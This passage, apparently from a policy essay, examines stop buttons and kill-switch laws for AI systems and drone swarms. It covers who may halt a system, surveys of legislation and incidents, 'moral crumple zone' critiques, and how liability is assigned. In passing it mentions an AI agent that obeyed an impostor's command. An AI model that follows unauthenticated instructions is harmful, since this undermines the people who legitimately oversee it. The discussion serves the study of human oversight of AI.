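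In a swarm, how many machines a stop button halts matters as much as who can press it. Suppose 1,000 residents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of pressing a stop button without good reason. If any of them could halt the entire swarm, the chance of at least one needless halt each day would be 63 per cent. If each press landed only the nearest drone, the swarm would lose about one drone a day. It is therefore reasonable to let anyone stop a single drone, but only a few people should be able to stop the whole swarm.

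Everyone else can still have a fast way to request the larger stop. Under California's rules for oil refineries, for example, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

Someone beside a machine may have no account or password. Perez imagines a software agent that lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is present. He proposes that physical equipment have a clearly marked manual control that anyone can use without technical knowledge.

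An open stop, which anyone can send, should only bring the unit to a safe state. The AI agent that obeyed an impostor might have done little harm if all it had done was shut itself down. Commands that delete data, transfer control or restart a unit need proof of who sent them.

### What laws say about stopping

Perez assesses rules on stopping by asking four questions:

- What is it possible to stop?
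- Who may stop it?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts?

Suppose a resident reports a drone flying at head height, but the conductor's screen shows it at 60 metres. The rules should specify whether the resident's report is enough to land the drone. It probably should be, since one needless landing does little harm.

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider has to build this function, and the organisation that uses the system has to assign people to oversee it. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence, and gives no public authority power over the button. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk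 systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

From July 2026, California's AB 1777 lets emergency officials message a driverless car company, which must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid a marked area within two minutes. This is more useful than ordering the cars to stop, because halted cars might block a fire engine, as they could have done in the San Francisco power cut. But a car at 40 kilometres per hour covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so the message is too slow to protect a firefighter standing in the road. The law also requires a voice link so that responders beside a car can speak to a remote operator.

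The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every attack. The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request operator input before continuing. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its link, it must not attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. For a swarm of such weapons, much of the human judgment may therefore come before launch.

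In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency because the power is spread across the central government, with no dedicated body to exercise it. Several agencies might each assume another is acting.

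In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after an incident that meets the bill's definition. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming.

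A government without a law designed for the purpose may use a less precise one. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users because a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not sort its users by nationality. It also disputed the evidence, arguing that the safeguard bypass was narrow and already known.

### What two surveys found

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding duties or powers to stop in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, Korea's Informatization Act and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system while it is running. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

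The survey leaves out rules for activities that existed before AI, including vehicle codes, so it does not show that driverless cars or drones lack such rules.

In Perez's incident study, described earlier, no stop occurred in 972 of 1,213 cases, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of these, someone could have used an available stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing.

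| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 |
| Systems acting with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

A law that gives officials the power to stop a system would therefore help with many kinds of AI, but swarms probably have more in common with the second row. Such a law would do little for a conductor whose drones have no working stop. Lawmakers would need to require a way to stop the drones and also decide who may use it.

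People and institutions stopped most of the 241 systems that halted. Companies withdrew 76, government bodies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Built-in technical stops halted only 32, although the database probably misses many technical stops that prevented harm.

The coding also adds uncertainty. Two language models coded the cases, and Perez resolved their disagreements. Before he did, the models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. He also checked 24 difficult cases in which both models agreed, and changed five. The coding rules counted harm from deepfakes spread on online platforms as a lack of legal authority, which increased the total for that category. The second row of the table is even less certain because few of the systems acted with little supervision.

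### Real control or only the blame

Critics argue that a person with a stop button often has responsibility without control. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Other legal scholars call the person in this position a "liability sponge" because she takes the blame. Companies may have an incentive to keep such a person even if she can't prevent anything.

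*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how an organisation can turn a principle such as human control into logs, thresholds and sign-offs, which then appear on the operator's screen as prompts to confirm. The operator remains formally responsible but may have no practical chance to interrupt the swarm or question its recommendation. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame her because she was nearest to the system. Researchers call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

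The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated. In 2004, a man whose wife and children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court recognised responsibility higher up when it convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide.

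The best argument for the button is that a person can use it without knowing what has gone wrong. Software responds to the dangers its designers anticipated, but a conductor who hears from a boat crew that a bridge has collapsed can halt the drones directing people towards it. Many failures also leave time to act. OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the intrusion at Hugging Face. A person who is accountable for the swarm also has a reason to demand better tools and to refuse an unsafe launch. At Docklands, postponing the show would have been easier than rescuing 500 drones in a high wind.

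Which side is right depends largely on how quickly the danger develops. Suppose the conductor needs 5 seconds to notice a problem and 5 more to decide, and the command takes another 3.4 seconds to reach every drone. At 10 metres per second, the drones fly 134 metres before the last one responds. She has no real control over a collision two seconds away, however prominent her stop button is. But she can stop a wrong instruction that spreads over half an hour, if her screen shows it.

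An owner can use drills to measure which failures the conductor can stop in time. If she stops 19 out of 20 simulated slow failures but only 1 out of 20 fast ones, the owner should not rely on her to stop the fast ones. Those need an automatic response, and it would be unfair to blame her when that response fails. The owner also should not punish her for stopping the swarm by honest mistake. If every needless pause counts against her, she will wait too long for certainty before stopping the swarm.

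### Who answers for an act nobody ordered

Longo argues that organisations need to assign responsibility to specific roles instead of assuming it will be clear afterwards. For a swarm, they can base the assignment on what a unit did and who could have prevented it.

If a drone leaves its search area to follow a drifting boat, and the owner allowed drones to start such tasks, the owner should answer for that choice. If a drone drops a load it had permission only to carry, investigators have to find out why. The manufacturer may have supplied faulty software, the owner may have entered the wrong permissions, or the conductor may have ignored an alert for ten minutes. More than one of them can be responsible.

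A swarm can cause harm even when no single unit is faulty. Suppose forty drones hover over one roof, each obeying its own limits, and the combined wind from their propellers tears away the tarpaulin sheltering a family. Every drone's log would show normal behaviour. The owner, who put the group in the air, should answer to the family. The orchestrator's developer may also be at fault if the software had no limit on how many drones could gather in one place.

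Making the owner liable first spares an injured person from having to trace a fault through several companies. The owner can compensate her and then recover the money from whoever caused the fault. The main objection is that an owner may be unable to inspect the software, so the rule could punish the wrong company and weaken the developer's incentive to fix faults. For the rule to be fair, the owner needs a right to see the developer's test results and logs, and a realistic way to recover the money.

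The legal duty to act can also fall on the company less able to stop the system. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. Perez points out that the original developer may still be running the model. The contract between the two companies should therefore state who must stop the system, how quickly, and whom the other can call at night.

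To assign responsibility afterwards, investigators need to know what caused each movement. Each drone's log should record whether it acted on a command, its collision avoidance or its own choice of task, and who was in charge of the drone at the time. The orchestrator should also save what was on the conductor's screen. Without that record, an investigator who knows which drone was about to fail could easily assume that the conductor should have known too.
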